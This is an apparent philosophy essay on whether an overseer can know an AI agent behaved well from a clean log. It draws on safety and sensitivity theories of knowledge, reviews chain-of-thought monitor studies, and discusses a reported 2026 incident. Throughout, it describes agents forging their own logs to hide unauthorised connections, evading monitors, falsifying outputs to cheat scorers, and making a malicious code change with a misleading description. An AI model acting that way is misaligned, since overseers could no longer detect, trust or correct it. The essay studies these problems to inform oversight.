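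Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times, and in 100 of those runs the agent takes an unauthorised action. The agent never touches the log, which records the action in 95 of the 100 bad runs and raises no false alarms. The overseer then gets 9,905 clean readings, 9,900 from good runs and 5 from bad ones, so about 0.05% of the clean readings are false. The likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a clean reading supports the belief that a run was good:

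Pr(clean reading | good run) / Pr(clean reading | bad run) = 1 / 0.05 = 20

A clean reading is 20 times as likely in a good run as in a bad one. Before the overseer looks at the log, the odds that a run was good are 99 to 1. After a clean reading, she multiplies those odds by 20 and gets 1,980 to 1, or 9,900 to 5.

Now suppose the agent forges the log in every bad run. All 10,000 readings are clean, and 100 of them (1%) are false. The overseer is still right 99% of the time, but learns nothing from the log, because the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of a good run stay at 99 to 1.

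Cases in between are probably more realistic. If the agent forges the log in 20 of the bad runs, and the log reveals 95% of the other 80, it reveals 76 of the 100.

| Log in the 100 bad runs | Clean readings | False clean readings | Share false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent forges none | 9,905 | 5 | 0.05% | 20 |
| Agent forges 20 | 9,924 | 24 | 0.24% | about 4.2 |
| Agent forges all 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 |

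A better recorder would hardly help in the middle case. Even if it caught all 80 bad runs in which the agent left the log alone, the other 20 of the 100 bad runs would still produce clean readings, so a clean reading could be at most 5 times as likely in a good run as in a bad one. In general, if the agent forges the log in a fraction f of its bad runs, this ratio cannot exceed 1/f.

In *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, Roush uses an example from Jonathan Adler to show why accuracy alone is misleading. In a factory where one widget in a thousand is defective, one worker approves every widget without looking. His colleague uses a detector that is wrong three times in a thousand. Out of a million widgets, he makes 1,000 mistakes and she makes about 3,000. But he approves all 1,000 defective widgets, while she approves only about three of them. Most of her mistakes are rejections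 of good widgets.

Roush argues against process reliabilism, the view associated with Goldman that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. On that view, the worker who never looks has the more justified beliefs. Roush then makes the two methods equally accurate. The detector is now wrong only once in a thousand times, and its user doesn't know how rare defects are, so she starts 50% confident that a widget is sound. When the detector approves a widget, she becomes 99.9% confident, the same as her colleague. Yet her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 999, while his has a ratio of 1 because he would have approved the widget even if it were defective.

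An overseer with a fully forged log is in his position, and she will stay accurate only while bad runs are rare. If the company gave the agent a different job and half of its runs went wrong, half of the forged log's clean readings would be false. The honest log would still miss 5% of bad runs, so fewer than 5% of its clean readings would be false.

### How much do chain-of-thought monitors catch?

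Melody Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) introduced a score for monitors that read a chain of thought, and other researchers have since adopted it. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), the score is the detection rate multiplied by the true-negative rate, the share of harmless cases the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that never flags anything scores 0 × 1 = 0, even though it would be right in 99% of the 10,000 runs. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and the honest log scores 0.95.

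The score weights missed bad runs and false alarms equally, but only a missed bad run makes an all-clear false. A monitor that catches every bad run and wrongly flags 5% of good ones also scores 0.95. None of its all-clears are false, while 5 of the honest log's 9,905 all-clears are. Anyone deciding how far to trust an all-clear therefore needs the two error rates separately.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports missed misbehaviour and false alarms separately for 22 language models acting as monitors. For most of them, missing less misbehaviour meant raising more false alarms. Openly available models missed significantly more misbehaviour than proprietary ones.

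OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish results of this kind, but the results are hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examined the three companies' disclosures and found no standard benchmark or configuration. OpenAI reports overall rates for ordinary conditions and separate scores for adversarial ones. Anthropic uses several adversarial datasets, and Google DeepMind's tests include honeypots, which are situations set up to tempt a model into misbehaving. All three also compare monitors that read the chain of thought with monitors that see only the model's actions. This comparison matters to an overseer because a monitor's high detection rate may come entirely from seeing the actions.

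*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) investigated what monitors' verdicts depend on. The researchers collected 237 step-by-step solutions by three frontier models to 79 difficult physics questions, without planting any errors. They recorded whether each final answer was right and where the reasoning first went wrong. In 130 solutions both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and in 83 the answer was wrong. In the remaining 24 the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, so a monitor could not find the fault by checking the answer.

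Eight models then read the solutions as monitors. Without the correct answers, their mean balanced accuracy was 63.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the true-negative rate, and guessing would give 50%. With the correct answers, it rose to 79.6%. The detection rate rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers. It did not improve on solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning (an estimated fall of 8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3), so the monitors had not become better at checking arguments.

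Yeadon and colleagues then left the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the monitors false answers labeled as correct. When the false answer matched a faulty solution's conclusion, the share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. When the false answer contradicted a flawless solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new cases the monitors claimed to have found the error in an intermediate step. So a monitor can point to a specific step even when it is reacting to the conclusion.

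An overseer usually has no answer key for what an agent did overnight, so the 63.7% figure is closer to her situation. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 63.7% of good runs and 63.7% of bad ones. An all-clear is then only about 1.75 times as likely after a good run as after a bad one. Over the 10,000 runs, about 0.6% of its all-clears would be false, compared with 1% for a monitor that never flags anything, and the overseer would have to handle roughly 3,600 false alarms.

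These numbers are only a rough guide, because a physics error is not misconduct and a model that makes one isn't trying to hide it. The labels are also uncertain. Physicists and a pair of AI models separately checked solutions for errors, and they agreed on 79% of the solutions that both reviewed. The researchers had to settle the label themselves for 16 of the 24 solutions that combined a right answer with faulty reasoning.

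### Why a detection rate does not settle one run

The overseer can't infer from even a very high detection rate that she would have noticed misbehaviour last night. The honest log described earlier catches 95 bad runs out of 100. Perhaps 95 of those runs involve a forbidden connection, which the log always records, and 5 involve a deleted file, which it never records. The detection rate is then 95% overall, but the chance of detection in any individual bad run is either 100% or 0%. Her belief that a particular run was clean is sensitive if the agent would have misbehaved in that run by making a forbidden connection, but not if it would have deleted a file, because then she would have noticed nothing.

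An overseer's belief about a particular agent can be sensitive even if the monitor's overall detection rate is poor. The monitor may miss half of all misconduct but be certain to catch the only kind that this agent could easily have committed.

An average can hide such differences. In Yeadon and colleagues' results, supplying the answers raised the overall score without improving detection where the conclusion was right. Roush makes a similar point about the widget detector. Its error rate stays the same whatever proportion of a batch is defective, but only for widgets from this factory, because the makers tuned it to the defects that this manufacturing process causes. A monitor's detection rate likewise applies only to the kinds of misconduct that its developers tested.

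Researchers also choose the test cases, whereas a misbehaving agent would choose its own way of misbehaving. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score how easily a person can follow a chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They say this measures default monitorability and complements, but does not replace, tests against deliberately evasive models. A high score is good evidence about a model that makes a mistake openly, but much weaker evidence about a scheming model, which would have a reason to hide what it was doing.

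Tests in which researchers tell a model to evade its monitor have the opposite limitation. Davies and Bearman note that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI concluded from tests of this kind that models in Astra's class could evade OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model to violate safety and security restrictions. The evasion tests show what the model can do when someone asks it to hide its reasoning. To apply the sensitivity condition, the overseer needs to know what the model would have done if it had misbehaved without being asked.

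A monitor's detection rate is also irrelevant to any run in which the monitor is switched off. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges the general problem when discussing its alignment tests, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". An overseer can partly address this by planting a violation in a repeat of last night's task, on the same machine and with the same recorder. If the log shows it, she has good evidence that she would have noticed a violation of that kind. But she planted this violation herself, and the agent had no reason to conceal it, as it might with one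 of its own.

### Is sensitivity the right condition?

Goldman's Henry looks at a real barn in a district full of façades. Whether his belief that it is a barn is sensitive depends on what would have stood there otherwise. If the farmer would have put up a façade, Henry would have taken it for a barn, so his belief is insensitive. If the plot would have been empty, he would have seen an empty field, so his belief is sensitive despite the façades on either side. Many people want to say that he doesn't know it is a barn even in this second case.

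A defender of sensitivity can reply that it is only one requirement for knowledge, and that Henry fails to meet another. Or she can accept that he knows, as those who think environmental luck is harmless already do. The same choice arises when an overseer's agent could not have tampered with its log, but other agents in the company forge theirs. If her agent had misbehaved, its log would have shown the violation, so the other agents don't affect whether her belief is sensitive.

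Williams and Sinhababu, in *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety*, present a counterexample that involves no nearby fakes. A man looks at a clock that he has always found reliable but that is now running backwards at the normal speed. He looks at 4.30, just as its hands pass 4.30, and correctly believes that it is 4.30. Unlike a stopped clock, this one responds to the time, so if he had looked a minute later, it would have shown 4.29 and he would not have believed that it was 4.30. His belief is therefore sensitive, but he is right only because he happened to look when the clock showed the correct time. Williams and Sinhababu argue that the case also defeats four safety-based accounts of knowledge, including Pritchard's.

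A monitoring gauge could fail in the same way. Suppose an agent is allowed up to 40 connections, and a gauge meant to show how many it has made instead shows how many it has left. The agent makes 20, the gauge shows 20, and the overseer correctly believes it has made 20. If it had made 21, the gauge would have shown 19, so she would not have believed it had made 20. Her belief is sensitive, but she doesn't know how many connections the agent made, because she is reading the wrong quantity.

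A defender could require that her method would also have given the right answer for other numbers. The gauge fails this stricter test, since 21 connections would have led her to believe there were 19. The defender must then say how many other answers have to be right, which resembles Zhao's problem of deciding which beliefs count towards safety. The difficulty doesn't arise in this form for a yes-or-no reading. If a monitor has only two possible answers and gives a different one when the facts are different, both of its answers are right.

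Other cases suggest that people can know things without having sensitive beliefs. In Ernest Sosa's example, a man drops a bag of rubbish down a chute that he knows to be in good repair, and correctly believes that the bag will soon be in the basement. Most people would say that he knows this, but he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Jonathan Vogel, in which 72 golfers play a very difficult hole on the course that hosts the Masters. A fan seems to know beforehand that they will not all score a hole-in-one there in the first round, although he would believe this even if they were going to.

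Someone who wants to keep the sensitivity condition could say that the man at the chute knows only that the bag will very probably arrive. But people form most of their beliefs about the future in the same way, so this reply implies that they know very little of what they expect. Sosa preferred the safety condition, which the man's belief meets because a bag could not easily have snagged in a chute in good repair.

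An overseer can be in the same position as the man at the chute. Suppose she blocks her agent's network access with a thoroughly tested firewall rule, then goes home believing that the agent will contact nobody. She would have believed the same thing if the rule had been about to fail. If he has knowledge, she probably does too, but she has it because of the firewall, before any log exists. A clean log the next morning gives her further evidence only if a firewall failure would probably have shown up in it.

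## Does an honest log give knowledge where logs could easily be forged?

A company runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent, each permitted to contact only two servers. In 300 of the runs, the agent contacts a forbidden server and forges its log to hide this. In the other 700, it keeps to its permissions and does not alter the log. All 1,000 logs show no unauthorised connections, and nobody could tell the forged logs from the genuine ones by reading them. The overseer, who doesn't know that agents forge logs, opens the log of run 412, which is genuine. She correctly believes that the agent in that run made no unauthorised connections.

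The recorder worked all night, nobody altered the file, and the log is clean because the agent contacted only the permitted servers, so her evidence has none of the faults of evidence from a crashed dashboard. But if she had opened the log of run 413, one of the forgeries, she would have formed the same kind of belief and been wrong. She is in much the same position as Goldman's Henry, who looks at a real barn in a district full of barn façades.

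Philosophers who think Henry lacks knowledge usually argue that his belief fails the safety condition, because he could easily have been wrong. Whether the overseer's belief is safe depends on how one states the condition.

### Three versions of the safety condition

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the versions of the safety condition that Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard have defended. Sosa's is a single conditional: if the person were to believe the proposition, it would be true. This is the contrapositive of the sensitivity condition, but the two are not equivalent, as an example from David Lewis shows. Olga goes to a party, and Boris stays at home to avoid her. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But if Olga had stayed at home, Boris might not have, because he would have been free to go. So a belief can be safe without being sensitive, like that of the man who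 drops his rubbish down a reliable chute.

Williamson holds that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. These cases include some in which she believes a related proposition or uses a slightly different method. Pritchard allows a little more error. He requires her belief to be true in all the very close possible worlds where she forms it in the same way, but only in most of the other nearby ones.

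| | Where an error destroys knowledge | Which false beliefs count | What fixes the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosa | In any close world | The same proposition, by the same method | He leaves this fairly open |
| Williamson | In any close world | The same or a similar proposition, on the same or a similar basis | A very detailed description, including facts the person can't detect |
| Pritchard | In any very close world, or in too many of the other nearby ones | Any proposition she might have believed in the same way | The method she really uses, even if she is mistaken about which it is |

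On Sosa's version, it matters only whether the overseer could easily have been wrong about run 412. If the agent in that run could not easily have contacted a forbidden server and hidden it, her belief is safe whatever happened in the other 999 runs. On Williamson's and Pritchard's versions, the false belief she would have formed about run 413 may also count, since she could have formed it with a single click.

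Henry's case has the same feature. When he thinks "that is a barn", his thought is about the object in front of him, which could not have been a façade if a barn is essentially a barn. His belief is therefore true in every close world. The encyclopedia gives this as a reason to count beliefs in other propositions too, since Henry could easily have looked at a façade and wrongly thought "that is a barn".

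Williamson's view of methods complicates this. Suppose one man always wears his wedding ring when he is married and another often wears one when he isn't. For Williamson, someone who judges from their rings that both are married uses two different methods, even if she doesn't know that the men differ. By the same reasoning, reading a log that an agent left alone and reading one that an agent forged may be different methods, in which case a mistake about run 413 wouldn't count against the overseer's belief about run 412. But seeing a barn and seeing a façade would then be different methods too, and Henry would know that he sees a barn.

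Williamson can avoid this result because he also counts errors made on a similar basis, but he offers no independent measure of similarity. He thinks whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we would say the person knows. He warns that anyone who applies the safety condition as a test, without reference to knowledge itself, will very likely get the wrong answer. His version therefore can't settle whether the overseer knows about run 412.

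A world in which the agent forged its log can be close to the actual one even if the agent would have had to start preparing the forgery hours before the overseer sat down. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Sally sees red shoes in a showroom under red lights. If the owner could easily have put out white shoes that morning, she doesn't know that the shoes are red, even though the owner would have had to act before she arrived. Likewise, an agent that could easily have forged its log at two in the morning creates a risk for someone who reads the log at nine.

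### What makes a forgery nearby?

If 300 of 1,000 logs are forged, an overseer who picks one at random has a 30% chance of being misled. Most defenders of a wide safety condition would agree that she could easily have been wrong.

The case is harder if run 413 was the only forgery. The overseer's chance of error was then one in a thousand, but she would still have been wrong if she had clicked one line lower. Pritchard measures how near a possible error is by how little would have to change for it to happen, so he denies that a lottery player knows she has lost before she hears the result. By that measure, a single forgery could prevent the overseer from knowing about any of the other 999 runs. This is a severe standard for a large company, which can hardly expect all its records to be accurate.

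Vandenburgh suggests a more forgiving measure, which counts a possibility as nearby if its probability is above some threshold. One forgery in a thousand may then be too improbable to matter, while 300 would not be. But a lottery player's chance of winning is far below one in a thousand. The threshold would have to be even lower than her chance to avoid implying that she knows she has lost, and then one forgery in a thousand would count as nearby too.

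On Vandenburgh's approach, the relevant probability is conditional on the output that the person sees. It therefore depends on the share of clean logs that are false, not the share of violations that agents hide. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, only 1% of the clean logs were false even when the agent hid every violation.

Vandenburgh also distinguishes between an adversary's ability to fool a system and the likelihood that one will try. Machine-learning researchers call a system adversarially robust if nobody can trick it with small or imperceptible changes to its input. Many systems aren't robust, and researchers have changed an image classifier's answer by altering a single pixel. Vandenburgh argues that people can still gain knowledge from such systems, because human judgement isn't robust in this sense either. A motivated person could disguise mules as zebras, and listeners can't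 always tell a lie from the truth. People still learn by looking at animals and listening to one another, because such deceptions are normally remote possibilities. A system's vulnerability is a problem only where an attack is likely enough.

So an overseer who learns that her agent had permission to overwrite its log still does not know whether forgery was a nearby possibility. That depends on how likely the agent was to use the permission. If it was likely, she could make the monitor harder to fool or take the permission away. Vandenburgh mentions securing a system against access as an alternative to making it robust, but adds that robustness may be necessary where nobody can secure the inputs and adversaries are sophisticated, as with automated accounts on social media.

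The comparison with zebras may be too reassuring, though. A zoo has little reason to disguise its mules, and the disguise would take work. But the agent with access to the log is the one whose conduct is in doubt, and it might be able to forge the log with very little effort. The overseer can't count successful forgeries, so she will find it hard to estimate how likely they are. It is often easier to find out which files an agent can write to than how often it would misuse them.

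She can't measure the risk by examining the log either. Vandenburgh imagines a patient with Covid whose chest X-ray produces a certain image. In another possible world the patient is healthy, but someone has hacked the hospital's records and replaced the X-ray with exactly that image. The distance between the two images is zero on any measure, but the worlds are very far apart because many facts about the first would have to change to bring about the second. Conversely, if the patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, the world would barely differ, but the pixels would no longer line up and the images might be far apart.

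A genuine clean log and a perfect forgery are also identical as data. The two situations differ by whatever would have to change for the agent to misbehave and replace the file. In the hospital, a forgery would require an intruder with a reason to tamper with one patient's record. If an agent has write access and regularly hides its violations, a slightly harder task may be enough.

### Genuine videos among deepfakes

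Philosophers have used the fake-barn case to argue that convincing forgeries can harm people who never encounter one. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) begins with Channel 4's 2020 alternative Christmas message, in which a deepfake of Queen Elizabeth II said she wanted to appear on a dancing programme. Deepfakes are made with machine-learning software that imitates a person's face and manner. Viewers could tell that something was wrong with the video, and an actress had to supply the voice. But software that Adobe and Princeton University demonstrated in 2017 can make a recorded speaker appear to say whatever the user types.

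The post argues that viewers will eventually be unable to tell deepfakes from genuine videos. Someone who watches a genuine video and believes it will then be right, but she could easily have watched a deepfake and believed that. Her true belief is unsafe for the same reason as Henry's. On this argument, deepfakes add false beliefs and also stop people from gaining knowledge from genuine videos.

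This conclusion needs a further premise, because a fake that nobody can detect may still be a remote possibility. If the only perfect deepfake in the world were on a laboratory computer, it would hardly threaten what people learn from the evening news. Vandenburgh supplies the premise when he discusses AI-made photographs and news stories. He says they undermine knowledge when a photograph someone encounters in a particular environment, such as social media, is likely enough to be fake.

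The relevant environment may be narrower than "online videos". Someone could watch the same recording of the Queen's message on the palace's official channel or get it from a stranger. The stranger could easily have sent a fake, but the official channel probably could not easily have shown one. Similarly, a log that a gateway sends straight to the overseer may contain the same text as a copy that has passed through the agent's machine, but the copy can be easy to forge even when the original is hard to forge.

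### Façades stay where they are, but agents make choices

The fake barns in Henry's district were there before he arrived, and his choice of road didn't affect them. An agent, by contrast, decides during its run whether to forge a log, and normally does so because it has something to hide. The overseer can therefore infer little from the share of forgeries in the fleet about how close run 412 came to producing one.

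Suppose all 1,000 agents are copies of the same model, and this model contacts forbidden servers whenever the permitted ones lack a file it needs. In run 412, the permitted servers happened to have the file. If it had been missing, the agent would have broken the rule and hidden the fact, so the overseer could easily have been wrong about this run. Her belief is unsafe even on Sosa's version of the safety condition, which considers only the proposition about run 412.

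Now suppose the 300 forgeries all came from a different model, trained to finish tasks by any means. The agent in run 412 had different training and was never close to breaking a rule. On Sosa's version, her belief is safe. On the wider versions, she may still lack knowledge because she could easily have opened one of the other model's logs, but this depends on how she chose what to read. If her job was to check only run 412, that risk is small.

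Henry faces only the risk of looking at a different object, since his barn was not going to turn into a façade. The overseer faces two risks, that she might have opened a different log and that the log she did open might have had different contents. The second risk is serious only if the agent was ready to forge its log and also came close to doing something it would want to hide, which depends on its task and its motives that night.

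An agent might also respond to the overseer's habits. Vandenburgh notes a similar effect in machine learning, where people who find out how an algorithm works may change their behaviour and so make it less accurate. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 logs are forgeries, but agents forge only when they expect a review, and the overseer reads the logs of 20 runs in which they expected one. The forgery rate is 1% across the fleet but could be as high as 50% among the logs she reads. An audit of randomly chosen logs would give her the 1% figure, which would badly mislead her about the logs she reads.

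### What the incidents of 2026 establish

The most detailed public evidence of agents falsifying records comes from the hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were taking cybersecurity tests under reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research describe what they found while working at OpenAI for a total of six days.

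The investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions. Greenblatt reports in a summary that agents deliberately produced false outputs in more than 96 of these, or over 7%. All the falsifications the investigators saw were tests that a reader could easily notice. Agents also altered some action logs, but the transcripts did not come from those logs, and the investigators saw no successful change to the underlying record in the week they studied.

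These false outputs differ somewhat from façades, which Henry could not have told from barns. An investigator who read an honest transcript from that week would probably have recognised a falsified one, so she was in less danger of error than the 7% figure suggests. But she could count only the falsifications that she or her software noticed, so the figure is a minimum. Agents that were already testing whether they could falsify a record may also have been close to producing a convincing forgery, and in those runs the possibility was probably close enough to worry anyone who relied on the transcripts alone.

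The agents' motives make the evidence harder to interpret. Most of the falsification was meant to get cheating past an automated scorer, and Greenblatt says that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. One of the most severe cases the investigators found was a malicious code change with a misleading description. The apparent rarity of motives to deceive people is somewhat reassuring about scheming, which involves deceiving overseers, but a record that an agent falsified to fool a program will equally mislead a person who reads it.

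The agents' chains of thought were more informative than the records they falsified. The investigators read the chains of thought to work out why agents had joined the attack, and found that the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked. So an agent can tamper with one signal while another still shows what it is trying to do, and an overseer who compares the two is less likely to be wrong than one who reads only the tampered signal.

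OpenAI had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It now says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have caught the first relevant activity, and alerted its security team, more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI states this without qualification, but Davies and Bearman say only that it would "likely" have happened. Their more cautious wording seems better, because OpenAI made the judgement afterwards and had used hindsight during its investigation to improve its monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. The outside investigators could not check the claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

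An alert also has to lead to action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but that staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that chain-of-thought monitoring offers much practical protection, because finding misconduct in one record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of records. Since the incident, OpenAI has required responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

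The 7% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because the transcripts came mostly from a week in which agents were cheating on very difficult tests, and OpenAI provided them so that the investigators could study that behavior. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public product. That measurement covers break-ins, not falsified records, but it shows how much the setting can change what an agent is likely to do. A violation that could easily have happened in a July test may be a remote possibility for a customer's agent built on a similar model.

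Other reports don't give the missing rate. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, but a count of incidents does not show how many runs had none. The companies' safety documents mostly describe how well a monitor could detect misconduct. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's statement that its Gemini 4 Argon model is harder to monitor than past models, though its chain of thought remains legible and free of spontaneous attempts to obscure it. Misconduct would be easier to miss in a model that is harder to monitor, but this does not show that misconduct is more common.

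An overseer who has read the reports is in a different position from Henry, who has no reason to suspect that there are façades in the district. She knows that agents have falsified records, which gives her some reason to doubt a clean log. If she also knows that her own agent works in similar conditions and can write to its log, she may no longer be justified in relying on that log. She would then fail to know because she lacks justification, which is a more ordinary reason than bad luck in her surroundings.

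### Does Henry know after all?

All of this matters less if Henry knows that he is looking at a barn. Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne argued in 2005 that people's judgements about such cases are unstable and depend heavily on the details. The overseer's case can be varied similarly. The 300 forgeries might be in the folder she has open, in a folder she never reads, or at another company that uses the same agent. Someone might have deleted them since last week. It seems natural to say she knows when the forgeries are at another company and to hesitate when they are in her folder, but there is no obvious point at which she would stop knowing.

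William Lycan doubted the usual verdict on Henry. Sosa moved away from safety in his later work and held that a belief amounts to a basic kind of knowledge if it is true because of the person's competence. Henry is right because of his eyesight, so he has this basic kind, although he lacks a higher kind that requires a competent grasp of his own reliability. The overseer of run 412 would have the basic kind too, since she read a working log correctly.

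Experiments also suggest that not everyone shares the usual verdict that Henry doesn't know. According to Cardiff University's post, studies have found that people without philosophical training are more inclined than philosophers to say that someone like Henry knows. One of the cited studies, by David Colaço and colleagues (2014), also found that older participants were less likely than younger ones to attribute knowledge in these cases. John Turri's experiments likewise found that people tend to attribute it. These results can't show who is right, and philosophers might be noticing a risk that others overlook. But an argument that assumes everyone would say Henry doesn't know is weaker if many people would say he does.

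Critics also complain that the argument for safety is circular. Defenders hold that knowledge requires safety partly because this explains why Henry lacks knowledge. But when they say he lacks knowledge because his belief could easily have been false, they already assume that knowledge requires safety. A defender can reply that other cases support the condition, such as the stopped clock, but an account that requires the truth of a belief to result from the person's ability explains the clock as well. The two accounts disagree about Henry, so a defender of safety needs the verdict on him to favor safety over the ability account, and that is where the verdict is most controversial.

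Paulson (2023), in *First-Class and Coach-Class Knowledge*, suggests as a compromise that Henry has a second-class kind of knowledge, called coach-class knowledge. The proposal relies on defeaters, which are reasons to give up a belief. Suppose someone believes that a wall is red because it looks red, and then hears that the lighting is unusual. If she learns that her informant is a habitual liar, her original reason is restored and she can trust her eyes again. If she learns instead that the lighting is indeed unusual but that someone has painted the wall red, she can still believe that it is red, but what she has heard about the paint replaces her original reason.

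Facts that a person hasn't learned can also be defeaters. Henry's reason is that the object looks like a barn, and he assumes that things in the district are generally what they seem. The façades count against this assumption. But if he learned both that the district was full of façades and that this building was real, what he sees would again be a good reason for his belief. Paulson therefore holds that Henry's main reason is sound but one of his assumptions is not, and that his belief is less accidental than one in a standard Gettier case but more accidental than ordinary knowledge.

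Some philosophers would object that second-class knowledge is an unnecessary category. Luck may come in degrees, but perhaps a belief counts as knowledge if it is free enough from luck. Paulson replies that this leaves only two categories, so we must group Henry either with the victims of Gettier cases, whose reasons cannot be restored, or with people who have no defeaters at all. He thinks either grouping would combine cases that have different explanations. Another worry is that undiscovered defeaters are so common that almost nobody would have first-class knowledge. Paulson accepts that it might be rare and says this would only show that most real knowledge falls short of the ideal.

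His distinction separates two overseers who seem equally lucky if we consider only how easily they could have been wrong. Suppose the overseer of run 412 investigates, discovers the 300 forgeries and stops trusting her logs. She then confirms that the agent in run 412 never touched its file, so the log she read that morning is good evidence again. Now suppose another overseer has read a forged log that happened to be accurate because the forbidden server refused the agent's connection. If she investigates, she will also end up with good evidence that no unauthorised connection took place, but it will come from the server's refusal rather than from the log.

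## What if the model would have forged the log but had no reason to?

Suppose an AI agent can write to its own log and would use this access to hide any unauthorised connection. One night the two permitted servers hold everything the agent needs, so it contacts no others and leaves the log alone. The overseer reads the log and correctly believes that the agent made no unauthorised connections. The log is accurate, and no other agent in the company has ever forged one, so she could not have opened a forgery instead. But if this agent had made an unauthorised connection, its log would have looked the same to her.

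Philosophers have argued about cases with this structure for more than twenty years. They were not writing about AI, so any verdict on the overseer has to be inferred from their views.

### A demon who did not need to act

*A new solution to the safety dilemma* (Mortini, 2022) quotes Christoph Kelp's version in full. Kelp borrows Russell and his clock from the stopped-clock story. A powerful demon wants Russell to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs and looks at the grandfather clock. The demon will do whatever this takes, but he is lazy, so he will act only if Russell doesn't come down at 8:22 of his own accord. If Russell came down at 8:21, the demon would make the clock show 8:22, and Russell would believe it. But Russell happens to come down at exactly 8:22, so the demon does nothing. The clock is working reliably, and Russell correctly believes that it is 8:22.

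Kelp modelled the case on Harry Frankfurt's 1969 examples about moral responsibility. In these examples, as Faria (2020) summarises them in *Is epistemic safety threatened by Frankfurt cases?*, someone chooses an action, and an outside force would have made him do the same thing if he had chosen differently. He could not have acted otherwise, but he still seems responsible for what he did, because the outside force never interfered. Kelp makes a similar claim about knowledge. Russell would have believed that it was 8:22 whenever he came down, but nobody interfered with how he formed his belief. He read a working clock correctly, so he seems to know the time.

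His belief is still unsafe, because it could easily have been false. If he had come down a minute earlier, at 8:21, he would have formed a false belief by the same method, which Kelp takes to be his ability to read a clock.

The overseer's case resembles Russell's because, in both, the event that would have made the belief false would also have triggered the tampering. The demon would have tampered with the clock if Russell had come down at another time, and the agent would have forged the log if it had misbehaved. Neither event happened, so there was no tampering. If Russell knows the time, the overseer apparently knows that her agent kept to its permissions.

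### The safety dilemma

Kelp compares this case with Goldman's fake barns. A satisfactory safety condition would have to be strict enough to imply that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, and lenient enough to allow that Russell knows the time. But both men could easily have been wrong, so any condition based only on how easily they could have been wrong seems bound to imply that both know or that neither does. Kelp calls this the safety dilemma. He thinks the sensitivity condition is also too strict for Russell, who would have believed that it was 8:22 even if it had been 8:21.

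The same dilemma arises for anyone who thinks an overseer can gain knowledge from an untouched log from a would-be forger, but not from a genuine log in a folder with 300 forgeries. She could easily have been wrong in both cases, so the difference between them must be something other than how easily she could have been wrong.

The dilemma depends on both verdicts being right, but philosophers dispute the one about Henry. *Saving safety from counterexamples* (Grundmann 2020) cites a 2016 experiment by Horvath and Wiegmann which suggests that most expert epistemologists do not share the textbook view that Henry lacks knowledge. If Henry knows, a lenient safety condition could allow for both his knowledge and Russell's. But as Mortini points out, giving up the usual verdict on Henry also removes one of the main reasons for adopting a demanding safety condition.

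Pritchard agrees that Henry lacks knowledge, but he thinks Russell lacks it too. He accepts that Russell's true belief is a cognitive achievement, since Russell reached it by reading the clock competently. But he thinks Russell's surroundings are as unfriendly as Henry's, and that an achievement that could so easily have been a failure is not knowledge. On this view, the overseer deserves credit for reading a working log correctly but does not know what her agent did. Mortini finds this hard to accept in Russell's case, because the demon did nothing and the clock was working.

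### Is the log as good as stopped?

Faria agrees with Pritchard and adds an argument. In his version, Mary comes down at 8:20, and the demon wants her to believe that it is 8:20. The clock would have shown 8:20 whenever she came down, so Faria argues that it is no better than a stopped clock, from which nobody can learn the time. Kelp objects that the clock was working perfectly when she looked at it. Faria answers that this makes no practical difference to Mary, because she could not have formed any other belief about the time by looking at it.

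The likelihood ratio supports this answer for the log. If the agent would hide every violation, a clean log has a ratio of 1, as it did when the agent forged the log in all 100 bad runs. Anyone who claims to have learned about the run from the log has to explain how, since the log would have been clean either way.

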